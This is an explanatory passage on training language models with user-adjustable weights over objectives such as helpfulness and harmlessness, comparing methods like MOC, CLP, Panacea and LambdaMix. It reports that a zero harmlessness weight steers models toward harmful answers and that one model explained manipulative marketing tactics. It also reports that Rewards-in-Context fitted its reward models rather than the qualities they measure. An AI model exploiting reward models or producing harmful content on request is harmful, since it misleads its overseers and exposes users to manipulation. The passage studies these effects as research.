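| Task | Model | With | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and harmlessness | Olmo 3 7B | **0.763** | 0.703 |
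| | Qwen3-4B | **0.791** | 0.768 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | **0.874** | 0.848 |
| | Qwen3.6-27B | **0.855** | 0.827 |
| Maths with format instructions | Olmo 3 7B | **0.529** | 0.514 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 0.656 | **0.737** |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | **0.810** | 0.759 |
| | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.890 | **0.898** |
| Rewriting comments for privacy | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.386 | **0.438** |
| | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.446 | **0.455** |

Standardizing helped all four models balance helpfulness against harmlessness, where the scores came from two learned scoring models with no common range. It helped only two of the four on maths and neither of the two tested on rewriting. Some of the differences could be chance, such as the 0.008 for the largest model on maths, because Karouzos and Aletras report one result for each configuration and the test sets had 300 maths problems and 111 comments.

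The drop for Qwen3-4B on maths is much larger. Karouzos and Aletras suggest that standardizing can upset a balance that was already reasonable. Both maths rewards already run from 0 to 1. One is for a correct answer, and the other is for the share of two format instructions that the response follows. Suppose that, in a group of eight responses, four have the right answer, and seven follow both instructions while the eighth follows only one. Before standardizing, the missed instruction lowers the eighth response's format reward by 0.5, half the penalty for a wrong answer. But the format rewards hardly vary within the group, so dividing by their small standard deviation raises that penalty to 2.8, compared with 1.9 for a wrong answer. At equal weights, missing one format instruction, such as the comma rule, then counts one and a half times as much as a wrong answer.

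The same thing could happen with harmlessness on an innocent question. All the answers are about equally safe, so the differences between their harmlessness scores are mostly noise, and standardizing magnifies that noise. If the scores are exactly equal, harmlessness has no influence on that update, whatever its weight.

A developer can avoid these swings by measuring the spread once, over a large dataset, and using the same figure for every prompt. Lee and colleagues don't rescale the rewards when they train MAESTRO's language model, so what a 50% setting means depends on the spread of their reward models' scores. Standardizing each group is a sensible default when the scales differ or are unknown. If both rewards have the same natural range, it's worth training with and without standardizing and comparing more than the hypervolume. On the rewriting task with Qwen3.6-27B, standardizing lowered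 the hypervolume slightly but removed all three cases in which giving privacy more weight had lowered the privacy score.

Putting the rewards on a common scale doesn't guarantee that the model will respond to the weights. Lee and colleagues tried to reproduce MO-ODPO, a 2025 method by Gupta and colleagues that compares two responses at a time and trains the model to prefer the one with the higher weighted sum of rewards. Without rescaling, whichever reward varies most decides nearly every comparison. Lee and colleagues rescaled the rewards, but after four passes through the data, the model's results barely changed with the weights. They suspect that Llama-2-7B did not produce varied enough responses at the start. If one response in a pair is better on both objectives, it wins at any weighting, so the comparison can't teach the model to use the weights.

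Standardizing also doesn't stop a model from concentrating on an objective that is much easier than the others. Liu and colleagues recommend giving the reward for the easier objective only when a response's score on the harder one reaches a threshold. In their experiments, this worked better than simply giving the harder objective more weight, and later changes to the weights had more of the intended effect. However, the threshold sets an order of priority that users can't change. Even if a user cared only about format, a perfectly formatted response would earn nothing unless it was also correct.

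### Checking that the objectives conflict

The user's weights can matter only if the objectives conflict. If one response is the best on every objective, it has the highest weighted sum whatever the weights, so a perfectly trained model will give that response at every setting.

Lee and colleagues describe a check that a developer can run before training and that takes little compute. The developer samples responses from the starting model, scores them with both reward models, and counts how often the two scores rank a pair of responses the same way. For unrelated rewards, this happens about 50% of the time. A much lower figure means that gains on one objective tend to come with losses on the other, and a figure near 100% means that the two rewards measure nearly the same thing. They report results on Anthropic's public comparison data (HH-RLHF), a set of risky questions called BeaverTails,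 and Reddit posts to summarise.

| Data | Objectives | Agreement | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness and helpfulness | 26.0% | −0.65 |
| BeaverTails | Harmlessness and helpfulness | 26.1% | −0.66 |
| BeaverTails | Humour and helpfulness | 35.6% | −0.43 |
| HH-RLHF | Humour and helpfulness | 38.3% | −0.35 |
| Reddit posts | Summary quality and faithfulness | 43.6% | −0.19 |
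| Reddit posts | Summary quality (another scorer) and faithfulness | 43.8% | −0.19 |

On the summarisation task, the rewards were nearly independent. With the second scorer for summary quality, MAESTRO wrote almost the same summary at every setting. This doesn't show that MAESTRO failed to follow the weights, because there was very little trade-off for any method to find. The results of MORLHF, which trains a separate model for each weighting, barely varied either.

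The check can warn of a problem, but it doesn't reliably predict the results of training. The two summarisation pairs have almost identical agreement, yet MAESTRO did produce a range of results with the original scorer, although other settings dominated many of them. The check also uses ordinary responses from the starting model, and objectives that are unrelated among those responses may still compete among the best ones. If the figure is close to 50%, a developer could train one specialist for each objective and score both specialists on both objectives. If their scores are close on each objective, there is no trade-off worth offering to users.

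### Weights as prices: maximizing the weighted sum

Most methods, including MORLHF, MAESTRO and LambdaMix, train the model to maximize the weighted sum. Suppose the rewards do conflict and share a scale, and that the Pareto front is the straight line $r_1+r_2=10$. A user asks for 60/40. Along the front, the weighted sum is

$$0.6\,r_1+0.4\,(10-r_1)=4+0.2\,r_1$$

This keeps rising until $r_1$ reaches 10, so the best point is (10, 0). The user gets none of the second objective despite giving it 40% of the weight. Any weight above 50% on the first objective gives the same result, and any weight below 50% gives (0, 10). At exactly 50%, every point on the line ties.

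The result is correct if the weights measure how much a point of each reward is worth. A point of the first reward is worth 0.6, a point of the second is worth 0.4, and the front lets you trade one for the other at a constant one-to-one rate, so the best choice is to maximize only the first. A mixture is best only if each additional point of one reward requires giving up more of the other. On a front shaped like a quarter circle, $r_1^2+r_2^2=100$, weights of 60/40 select (8.3, 5.5), and the selected point moves gradually as the weights change. The selected point therefore depends on the shape of the front as well as on the weights, and users can't see the shape. Lee and colleagues cite a 1997 analysis by Das and Dennis showing that evenly spaced weights generally produce very unevenly spaced points.

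In practice, language models switch less abruptly, for two reasons. Researchers average scores over many prompts, and the answers to different prompts switch at different weights, so the average changes gradually even if each answer jumps. The KL penalty, which keeps the model close to its starting point, also makes the switch more gradual. Suppose the starting model's answers are spread evenly along the line $r_1+r_2=10$, and the penalty strength $\beta$ is 0.2, the value that Lee and colleagues use. The best model under the penalty then has an average $r_1$ of 5.0 when the weight on $r_1$ is 50%, 6.6 at 52%, 8.1 at 55% and 9.0 at 60%. Most of the change still happens within a few percentage points of 50%.

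The problem is worse where the front has a dent. Suppose only three answers are possible, with rewards of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). Nothing dominates (4, 4), so it belongs to the Pareto front, and a cautious user may well prefer it. But its weighted sum is 4 at every weighting, while the better of the other two always scores at least 5, so no choice of weights selects it. This is because all the points with a given weighted sum lie on a straight line. Raising the sum moves the line outward, and the last part of the front it touches is a bulge or an end, never the inside of a dent. Training a separate model for each weighting doesn't help, because those models maximize weighted sums too.

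Randomizing partly solves this problem. If the model gives (10, 0) half the time and (0, 10) the other half, its average is (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both objectives. If a model can mix its behaviours freely, the set of achievable averages has no dents. Lee and colleagues make this point but call free mixing an idealization for any single model. A model also can't randomize if the developer makes it always choose the most probable next token, as Karouzos and Aletras did in their tests.

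Randomizing between the two extremes balances the objectives on average, but not within each answer. With a risky question, half the users would get full instructions, half would get a flat refusal, and nobody would get a moderate answer. The weighted sum doesn't favour randomizing either. At 50/50, the coin flip scores 5, the same as either extreme, and at 60/40 it still scores 5 while (10, 0) scores 6. A user who wants every answer to be acceptable on both objectives needs a requirement that a weighted sum can't express, such as a guaranteed minimum for each.

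### Weights as targets: hitting stated scores

Instead of stating how much each objective matters, a user could state the score each should reach. With the request "helpfulness 4, harmlessness 4", the user can directly specify the answer in the dent. SteerLM (Dong et al., 2023) puts the desired scores in the prompt and relies on supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example responses. Controllable Preference Optimization (Guo et al., 2024) also puts a desired level for each objective in the prompt, but trains the model to follow those levels with an extension of direct preference optimization.

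In *Rewards-in-Context*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2024) train such a model by first scoring every response in a dataset of prompts and responses with every reward model. They standardize the scores over the whole dataset, round them to one decimal place and add them to the prompt. If a response scored 1.3 for helpfulness and −0.4 for harmlessness, its prompt ends with those two numbers. The model then learns to reproduce each response from its prompt and scores. Bad responses are useful too, since they teach the model what a low score looks like. At test time, the user's numbers replace the measured ones.

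This approach teaches a model little about scores that are rare in its data. In HH-RLHF, most responses have middling scores, and few are near the front. Yang and colleagues therefore added a second stage, in which they asked the trained model for responses with the maximum score on every objective but one and a random score on the other. They scored the responses, discarded any that fell below the 70th percentile on every objective, and trained the model again on the rest, along with the better responses from the original data.

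Users of Rewards-in-Context still give weights, so the system has to convert them into target scores. Yang and colleagues found that the obvious linear conversion usually produces targets that fall short of the front. It turns a weight of 70% into a target 70% of the way from the lowest score in the data to the highest. On the quarter-circle front, for example, a 50/50 request would become a target of (5, 5), although (7.1, 7.1) is possible.

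They derived better conversions by assuming a shape for the front and finding the point on it with the highest weighted sum. If $z_m$ is the target for objective $m$, as a fraction of its range, the problem is

$$\max_{z}\;\sum_{m} w_m z_m\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Big(\sum_m z_m^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}\le 1$$

The number $p$ sets the assumed shape of the front. With two objectives, $p=2$ gives a quarter circle. As $p$ grows, the front approaches a square, meaning the objectives hardly conflict. For a perfect square, the best target is the maximum on every objective regardless of the weights, so the weights would have no effect. Yang and colleagues therefore adjusted that case by hand. With two objectives, a weight of at least 50% puts the target at the top of the range, and a smaller weight $w$ puts it at a fraction $2w$ of the range. The table gives the targets for both objectives as percentages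 of their ranges.

| Weights | Linear | Quarter circle ($p=2$) | Adjusted square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50, 50 | 71, 71 | 100, 100 |
| 70/30 | 70, 30 | 92, 39 | 100, 60 |
| 90/10 | 90, 10 | 99, 11 | 100, 20 |
| 100/0 | 100, 0 | 100, 0 | 100, 0 |

Yang and colleagues say the choice between the last two columns made little difference, and they used the adjusted square because it is simpler. But the adjusted square sets combinations of target scores that a model usually can't reach. If helpfulness and harmlessness conflict, no answer has the maximum score on both. The conversion works because higher targets generally lead to higher scores, even if the model misses the targets. A user who wants a particular score would have to bypass the weights and know which combinations of scores are possible for the question.

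In a weighted sum, a weight of zero means that an objective doesn't matter, but all three conversions turn it into a target equal to the lowest score for that objective in the data, as the bottom row of the table shows. A user who moves the slider to 100% helpfulness is therefore, in effect, asking for an answer as harmful as the worst in the dataset.

Target scores also depend heavily on the reward models that produced them. Lee and colleagues rescored existing responses from several methods using reward models that were not used in training. MAESTRO still scored highest, but Rewards-in-Context, which had scored well on the original reward models, fell well behind the methods trained by reinforcement learning. Lee and colleagues conclude that it had fitted the original reward models rather than the qualities they were meant to measure. A helpfulness target of 1.3 may therefore mean little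 under any other measure of helpfulness.

### Weights as shares: matching the rewards to the weights

Many people would probably expect a 60/40 request on the front $r_1+r_2=10$ to give (6, 4), with rewards in the same proportion as the weights. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *One Model for All*, build this expectation into training. Their method, Multi-Objective Control (MOC), maximizes the weighted sum but subtracts a penalty when the rewards stray too far from the weights:

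$$\max_{\theta}\; c_1\sum_{m} w_m J_m\;-\;c_2\,\max\!\Big(0,\;\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}(\bar r_m-w_m)^2-\phi\Big)$$

Here $J_m$ is the usual training goal for objective $m$, including its KL penalty, and $\bar r_m$ is the model's average reward on that objective when the user's weights are $w$. The tolerance $\phi$ is 0.1 in the language-model experiments. MOC recalculates the coefficients $c_1$ and $c_2$, which sum to 1, at every step. In principle, it sets them so that the update improves both parts of the formula whenever possible. Doing this exactly would take too much computation for a language model, so He and colleagues use an approximation that takes less.

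He et al. illustrate the idea with a simple game in which a character can either fish or gather wood. Each attempt succeeds half the time and an episode lasts 200 steps, so the expected numbers of fish and pieces of wood always add up to 100, which again makes the front a straight line. They trained a separate agent on the weighted sum for each of nine weightings, from 10% to 90% wood. These agents mostly collected just one item. A single MOC agent produced mixtures close to the requested proportions at all nine settings.

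He and colleagues present this as a failure of the weighted sum to follow the user's preferences, but the agents trained on it did what the formula rewards. If wood is worth 0.6 and fish 0.4, gathering only wood earns the most. That would be the right behaviour in the Minecart game, where the weights are market prices. Someone who wants both wood and fish would prefer MOC. The experiment shows that the two definitions differ and that one agent can learn proportions, but it can't show which definition users mean.

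Proportions also suit this game unusually well, because fish and wood are both counted in whole items, both counts start at a true zero, and both items are equally easy to get. Suppose instead that one reward runs from 0 to 10, the other runs from 0 to 1, and the front is a straight line between the two extremes. If a user asks for 50/50 and the raw rewards have to be equal, the only point on the front that qualifies is (0.91, 0.91), which is 9% of the first range and 91% of the second. Maximizing the weighted sum errs in the opposite direction and selects (10, 0). Matching raw rewards to weights therefore makes no sense when the scales differ.

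Proportions also need a meaningful zero. Adding 5 to every helpfulness score doesn't change how a weighted sum ranks the responses, because they all gain equally, but it does change the ratio of helpfulness to harmlessness. Scores from reward models have an arbitrary zero and are often negative. Enforcing proportions can also lower quality when the objectives don't conflict. Where (10, 10) is possible, an 80/20 request would be met by (10, 2.5), which lowers the second score without raising the first. MOC's penalty encourages this result, though its weighted-sum term works against it.

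MOC does not use raw rewards for language models. It rescales each reward with a running mean and standard deviation:

$$\bar r=\frac{r-\text{mean}}{2\times\text{standard deviation}}+1$$

This fixes the difference in scale, but an average response now scores 1, so a weight of 100% sets the target at only an average reward. A weight of 50% sets it one standard deviation below average, and a weight of zero sets it two below. As long as the running mean tracks the model's current average reward, nearly every target is below that average. The penalty therefore mostly pushes rewards down, and it pushes hardest on the objective with the least weight. As with Rewards-in-Context, a user who gives harmlessness no weight steers the model towards harmful answers rather than merely allowing them.

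Holding back the neglected objective could still make a model easier to adjust by moving its results further apart. That would fit an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B in which He and colleagues removed one part of the formula at a time. The full method reached a hypervolume of 10.9. Without the penalty, the hypervolume fell to 6.3, and the results followed the order of the weights much less reliably. With only the penalty, it fell to 1.9, and the results bore almost no relation to the weights. If matching the rewards to the weights produced the control, the penalty alone should have produced some of it.

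In the main comparison, with Llama-2-7B, MOC had the highest hypervolume on both pairs of objectives.

| Objectives | MOC | Rewards-in-Context | MORLHF | Rewarded Soups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humour and helpfulness | **14.176** | 6.692 | 6.769 | 6.100 |
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | **10.220** | 9.257 | 9.047 | 8.905 |

The lead is large for humour and fairly small for harmlessness. MORLHF was at a disadvantage because He and colleagues ran it at only five weightings and the other methods at eleven, and extra points can only increase the area covered. In a further comparison, MODPO had a hypervolume of 3.7, but this is weak evidence about the method because it came from a single model trained at 50/50. With humour, helpfulness and harmlessness together, MOC scored 50.3 and Rewards-in-Context 27.6. MOC also had the higher hypervolume on weights left out of its training.

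Karouzos and Aletras got much weaker results when they adapted MOC to their own training set-up, with GRPO-style advantages and a tolerance of 0.05. For helpfulness and harmlessness, two of the four models had a lower hypervolume after training than before: Olmo 3 7B fell from 0.367 to 0.353, and Qwen3-4B from 0.620 to 0.527. The other two improved slightly. On maths with format instructions, where both rewards run from 0 to 1, MOC improved all four models but stayed well behind LambdaMix. Karouzos and Aletras developed a rival method, so their adaptation may not show MOC at its best. Still, the losses are what you would expect if the penalty sometimes worsens models that already score well.

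## Choosing where the weights enter the model

*Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) divides existing methods for giving a model the user's weights into two groups. Prompt-based methods write the weights into the input text, and parameter-based methods use them to change the model's parameters. Both can train a model towards the same goal, the weighted sum of the objectives averaged over many weightings. Studies disagree about which gives users more control. One from November 2026 found that changing the parameters worked much better, while one from October 2026 found that a prompted model beat a well-known parameter-based method.

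### Writing the weights into the prompt

At each training step, a program draws a weighting, say 80% harmless and 20% helpful, and adds it to a question as text. The model writes a response, and the training algorithm combines the response's harmlessness and helpfulness scores using the same weights. Training then makes responses with high combined scores more likely when the prompt includes that weighting.

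The wording differs between methods. After its percentages, MAESTRO adds an instruction to favour the objective with the higher weight when objectives conflict, then a one-line description of each objective. Humour, for example, is described as brief, casual replies with quick clarifying questions or playful asides. When Lee and colleagues removed the instruction and the descriptions, the model covered less of the range at the extremes, and its trade-offs between humour and helpfulness worsened most.

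Wang and colleagues wrote each number five times, as in "factuality: 0.4 0.4 0.4 0.4 0.4". They found that repetition helped the model respond to the weights, but more repetition did not always help more. MOC, the method of He and colleagues, uses special tokens, which are extra vocabulary entries whose meaning the model learns during training.

Putting the weights in the prompt requires no extra parameters, and a server can easily process requests with different weights together. It also builds on what the model has already learned about words like "harmless." But the weights are only a few tokens in a prompt that may contain hundreds. "Be 80% harmless" and "Be 70% harmless" are nearly identical texts, and the model has to learn from rewards alone that the difference should affect its answer. Lee and colleagues point out that the rest of the prompt can weaken the weights' influence, especially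 when the question is long.

### Averaging copies of the parameters

Wang and colleagues' method, Conditional Language Policy (CLP), keeps several copies of some of the model's parameters, one for each objective, and averages them using the user's weights:

$$\theta_S(w)=\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\,\theta_S^{(m)}$$

Here $S$ is the part of the network with a separate copy for each objective, and $\theta_S^{(m)}$ is the copy for objective $m$. All weightings share the other parameters.

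CLP uses the same formula as Rewarded Soups but also averages during training. It draws a weighting, averages the copies, generates a response with the averaged model, and uses that response to update each copy in proportion to its weight. At 90/10, the first copy's gradient (the direction and size of the change computed in training) is nine times as large as the second's, and at 100/0 the second copy doesn't change.

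Wang and colleagues tried three choices of $S$:

- **All layers.** Every objective has a full copy of the model, so three objectives need three times the memory. For a model with 220 million parameters, that is 660 million.
- **Attention layers.** These are the parts that let the model draw on earlier tokens when it processes the current one. Wang and colleagues put the extra memory at 20% of what the all-layer version adds, which would bring the same model to about 308 million parameters.
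- **The last layer.** This layer turns the network's internal result into a score for each possible next token. Copying only this layer takes the least memory.

The last layer is linear, so averaging its copies is the same as averaging the token scores they produce. MOD mixes specialists by the same rule, but here the specialists share everything before the last layer. The shared part computes the same features for a given text whatever the weights are, which limits how much the weights can change the output.

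CLP can also adjust how close the model stays to its starting point, by including the starting model in the average. Wang and colleagues write the training goal as $(1-\kappa)$ times the reward minus $\kappa$ times the KL divergence. If $\kappa_{\min}$ is the weakest penalty on offer, the starting model's share of the average is

$$\frac{\kappa-\kappa_{\min}}{\kappa\,(1-\kappa_{\min})}$$

With $\kappa_{\min}=0.01$, a user who doubles the penalty to 0.02 gets an average in which the starting model has a 50.5% share. The formula comes from the exact solution for mixing predictions, so it is only an approximation when applied to parameters.

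For any weighting, CLP computes the average once, before generation starts. After that, it runs at the speed of an ordinary model.

### Putting the weights in an adapter

Copying whole layers of a large model adds many parameters, so later methods put the trade-off weights in a low-rank adapter. An adapter leaves the original weight matrix $W_0$ frozen and adds the product of two thin matrices, $BA$. The *rank* is the number of columns in $B$ (and rows in $A$). A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix contains about 16.8 million numbers, while a rank-8 adapter for it contains only 65,536.

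Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, write the adapter as a singular value decomposition, a sum of simple patterns that each have a number for their strength (the singular value). Some of these numbers come from training, and the others are the user's weights:

$$W(w)=W_0+\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}+s\sum_{m=1}^{M}w_m\,u_{k+m}v_{k+m}^{\top}$$

Each pattern is the product of a column $u$ and a row $v^{\top}$. The first sum contains $k=8$ patterns that work the same way for every user. The second contains one pattern per objective, and the user's weight for that objective sets the pattern's strength. Training adjusts the patterns, the strengths $\sigma_i$ and a scale $s$ for each weight matrix.

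The scale matters because the learned strengths were mostly between 0.00001 and 0.01, while a preference weight can be as high as 1. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the scale in advance, every value they tried between 1 and 0.00001 gave much worse trade-offs than learning it. They also found that adapting only the attention layers, the feed-forward layers or the first ten layers worked about as well as adapting the full network, but adapting only the last ten layers did worse. CLP's last-layer version was also its weakest, so the weights probably need to act early enough for later layers to build on their effect.

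In a test of helpfulness against harmlessness on a fine-tuned Llama-1 model, Panacea reached a hypervolume of 915, compared with 517 for Rewarded Soups. It also beat a set of 11 separately trained models. On Llama-2 it again had the larger hypervolume, 840 to 519, although its results were less evenly spaced. These comparisons did not include prompting.

LambdaMix gives each objective a whole adapter instead of a single pattern. Karouzos and Aletras took this design from PaLoRA, a 2025 method for supervised learning, and used it with reinforcement learning:

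$$W(w)=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}\sum_{m=1}^{M}w_m\,B_mA_m$$

The rank $r$ is 8 and the constant $\alpha$ is 128, so the adapters' contribution is multiplied by 16. Every $B_m$ starts at zero, so the model initially behaves like the original at every weighting.

A layer with two inputs and two outputs shows how the mixture works. Suppose $\alpha/r=1$, the adapters have rank 1, and training has produced these matrices:

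$$W_0=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},\quad B_1A_1=\begin{pmatrix}1\\2\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix},\quad B_2A_2=\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

For a user who wants 70% of the first objective and 30% of the second, the layer becomes

$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}+0.7\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix}+0.3\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1.7&0.3\\1.4&0.7\end{pmatrix}$$

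If both inputs are 1, the outputs are 2.0 and 2.1 at 70/30, and 2.0 and 0.9 at 30/70. The first output stays the same because each adapter alone would raise it from 1 to 2. The second changes because the first adapter alone would raise it to 3 and the second alone would lower it to 0. So the weights matter only where the adapters' effects differ. If training leaves the two adapters nearly identical, changing the weights barely changes the outputs.

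A single layer's output changes linearly with the weights, but the whole model's output does not, because the weights alter many layers at once and there are nonlinear steps between the layers.

The table shows how many numbers each method stores for one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, in addition to the original.

| Method | Two objectives | Each further objective |
|---|---|---|
| CLP, if it copies this matrix | 16,777,216 | 16,777,216 |
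| Panacea, 8 shared patterns | 81,929 | 8,192 |
| LambdaMix, rank 8 | 131,072 | 65,536 |
| Prompting, with one rank-8 adapter | 65,536 | 0 |

Panacea adds only one pattern for each new objective, so its memory use grows slowly. LambdaMix uses eight times as much memory per new objective, but that is still tiny compared with another copy of the matrix. Both adapters let a server process users with different weights together, because the server can compute each adapter's output separately and scale it for each user. A server that handles only one weighting can instead add the mixture to the original matrix in advance.

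### Between the two: a learned prefix

Ren, Xiao and colleagues, in *COS-DPO* (2025), put the weights in the model's input without writing them as text. A language model first converts each token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers. COS-DPO adds eight "virtual tokens" in front of the real ones. These have learned embeddings but correspond to no words, and the user's weights rescale them:

$$P(w)=P\odot\big(F(w)\,G(w)\big)$$

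Here $P$ is the learned block of eight embeddings, and $\odot$ multiplies two matrices entry by entry. $F$ and $G$ are small neural networks that turn the weights into two thin matrices, whose product has the same shape as $P$. The weights enter as exact numbers, so 0.70 and 0.71 produce slightly different inputs, and the model doesn't have to learn what the digits mean. For a model with 4,096-number embeddings, $P$ has 32,768 numbers, however many layers the model has, and $F$ and $G$ add some more. Ren and colleagues also train an ordinary adapter, which doesn't depend on the weights.

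COS-DPO learns from labelers' comparisons, with a separate set for each objective, and needs no reward model. Its training goal is

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{w\sim p}\Big[\sum_{m=1}^{M} w_m\,\mathcal{L}_m(\theta,w)\Big],\qquad \mathcal{L}_m(\theta,w)=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\beta\Delta_w)\big]$$

As in MODPO, $\Delta_w$ is $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ for the preferred response minus the same quantity for the rejected response, but here $\pi$ also depends on the weights. The average in $\mathcal{L}_m$ is over the comparisons for objective $m$.

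On a safety dataset, COS-DPO had a hypervolume of 0.194 with the small model GPT-2, compared with 0.177 for separately trained models and 0.184 for merged specialists. With the larger Alpaca-7B, COS-DPO and the separately trained models both scored 0.169, and the merged specialists scored 0.143. These scores measure how well each model's probabilities match labelers' choices between existing responses, not whether the text it writes changes as users would expect.

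### The first comparison, on small models

Wang and colleagues published the first detailed comparison of prompting and parameter averaging in July 2024. They trained Google's T5 models, mostly the 220-million-parameter version, to summarise BBC news articles. They used the same range of weightings to train both methods, so the main difference was how the weights entered the model.

CLP and the prompted model both mostly beat Rewarded Soups when Wang and colleagues traded factuality against either of the other two rewards. But changing the weights had little effect on the prompted model's results, which were bunched together. CLP responded well to the weights after 10,000 training steps if it copied all layers or the attention layers. The prompted model took 60,000 steps to become adjustable, and even after 90,000 its results covered a narrower range than CLP's had at 10,000. The last-layer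 version of CLP was also slow to respond.

One article was about the broadcaster Dave Cash, whose first name did not appear in the text. With most of the weight on factuality, the all-layer version of CLP referred to him only as "a radio DJ". With most of the weight on similarity to a reference summary, it added detail and called him Kenny Cash, confusing him with another DJ in the article. The prompted model wrote the same sentence at both settings, calling him Kenny Cash.

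Prompting depended heavily on model size. When Wang and colleagues traded factuality against summary quality, prompting's results collapsed to a single point whatever the weights on the smallest T5, with 60 million parameters, but spread out much more on a version with 770 million. Even on the larger model, Gemini 1.0 Ultra preferred CLP's summaries more often than prompting's, by 11.6 percentage points for the all-layer version of CLP and 16.5 for the attention version. Putting the weights in the prompt as well as using them to average the parameters helped slightly with one pair of rewards and made little difference with another.

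These models are tiny by current standards, and the trend with size suggested that prompting might catch up as models improved.

### LambdaMix against prompting on larger models

In November 2026, Karouzos and Aletras repeated the comparison on four models with 4 to 27 billion parameters. Their prompting baseline used the same number of training responses as LambdaMix and put rewards on a common scale in the same way. They tested each model at 11 weightings.

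Two of their measures show how much control a user has. The *span* is the difference between the highest and lowest average score on an objective across the weightings. A *reversal* is a step where an objective's weight goes up but its average score goes down. There are ten steps between 11 weightings, so a model that ignored its weights would have about five reversals per objective by chance. The table gives the results for helpfulness and harmlessness, in that order.

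| Model | Method | Spans | Reversals | Hypervolume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | LambdaMix | 3.743, 4.939 | 0, 0 | 0.763 |
| | Prompting | 0.432, 0.459 | 5, 5 | 0.440 |
| | Routed experts | 6.110, 6.638 | 0, 1 | **0.784** |
| Qwen3-4B | LambdaMix | 0.787, 0.319 | 0, 3 | **0.791** |
| | Prompting | 0.476, 0.153 | 6, 3 | 0.747 |
| | Routed experts | 1.041, 0.270 | 4, 5 | 0.758 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | LambdaMix | 1.931, 1.982 | 1, 0 | **0.874** |
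| | Prompting | 0.300, 0.379 | 3, 2 | 0.776 |
| | Routed experts | 0.823, 0.740 | 5, 3 | 0.760 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | LambdaMix | 1.108, 1.684 | 1, 0 | **0.855** |
| | Prompting | 0.418, 1.205 | 5, 1 | 0.796 |
| | Routed experts | 0.784, 0.558 | 5, 4 | 0.766 |

On Qwen3.5-9B, LambdaMix's spans are more than five times as wide as prompting's. If the helpfulness scores follow the usual rule for reward models, a gap of 1.931 points means the more helpful response should win about 87% of comparisons. A gap of 0.300 means it should win about 57%, which a user would hardly notice.

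LambdaMix achieved its wider range without giving worse answers. At a weighting of 40% helpfulness and 60% harmlessness on Qwen3.5-9B, it scored 5.50 for helpfulness and 8.62 for harmlessness. No competing method reached either score at any setting.

Prompting was weaker on some models than on others. On the 27-billion-parameter model, it changed harmlessness by 1.205 points with a single reversal, fairly close to LambdaMix. On Qwen3-4B, neither method gave users much control over harmlessness. On Olmo, prompting's results look like those of a model whose outputs don't depend on the user's weights.

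The gap was also large on maths problems with formatting instructions. With LambdaMix, as the weight on accuracy rose from 0 to 100%, the largest model's accuracy rose at each step, from 47% to 95%, while the share of instructions it followed fell at each step, from 98% to 75%. With prompting, accuracy varied by only 7 percentage points and instruction-following by 3.

These are averages over many prompts, and individual answers can differ from them. Karouzos and Aletras asked the Qwen3.5-9B version of LambdaMix about manipulative marketing techniques. With no weight on helpfulness, it declined and offered ethical strategies instead. With helpfulness and harmlessness weighted equally, it explained artificial scarcity and warned against fake countdown timers. With all the weight on helpfulness, it described how an inflated original price makes a discount look better. The harmlessness score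 fell from 10.6 to 5.8, then rose to 7.8, although the weight on harmlessness decreased at both steps.

### The loss to routed experts

The routed experts, which beat LambdaMix on Olmo 3 7B, are two specialist adapters and a third made by merging them. A router combines two of the three according to the user's weights. This method also changes the parameters, so its better result is not evidence in favour of prompting.

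The helpfulness and harmlessness figures for Olmo are inconsistent, which may affect this comparison. Karouzos and Aletras report a helpfulness span of 0.53 for their five specialists, but 2.95 for a straight-line merge of two of them. The merge should be identical to those two specialists at its ends, and its scores rise steadily in between, so its span shouldn't be larger than the specialists' span. The merge and the routed system may have used adapters from a different training run. The maths figures for Olmo don't have this problem, and the routed experts did better there too, so they probably do outperform LambdaMix on this model.

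### Why the weights must act in two places

During training, LambdaMix uses the weights both to mix the adapters and to combine the rewards. Karouzos and Aletras tested whether it needs both uses by fixing the weights at 50/50 in one or both places while training Qwen3.5-9B. They then tested every version at the same 11 adapter mixtures.

| What varied in training | Helpfulness span | Harmlessness span | Hypervolume |
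|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter mixture and reward weights | 1.931 | 1.982 | 0.874 |
| Adapter mixture only | 0.116 | 0.108 | 0.814 |
| Reward weights only | 0.138 | 0.175 | 0.796 |
| Neither | 0.117 | 0.169 | 0.820 |

Varying only the adapter mixture or only the reward weights gave users no more control than varying neither. If only the mixture varies, every mixture is trained towards the same 50/50 balance, so nothing in training pushes the adapters to behave differently. If only the reward weights vary, the training goal changes from one update to the next, but the model always generates with the same mixture. Its output can't depend on which goal applies, so training produces a compromise. The same pattern appeared on the maths and rewriting tasks. On maths, the accuracy span fell from 0.287 to 0.050 with only the mixture varying and to 0.017 with only the reward weights varying.

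The ablation also rules out extra capacity as the explanation for LambdaMix's advantage over prompting. LambdaMix had 13.2 million trainable parameters and the prompted model had 6.6 million, but all four versions in the table have the same two adapters, and three of them barely respond to the weights.

But it can't show that adapters are a better place for the weights than the prompt. A prompted model also uses the weights twice, in its input text and in its reward, so it meets the same requirement in a different way.

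### A prompted model that beat Panacea

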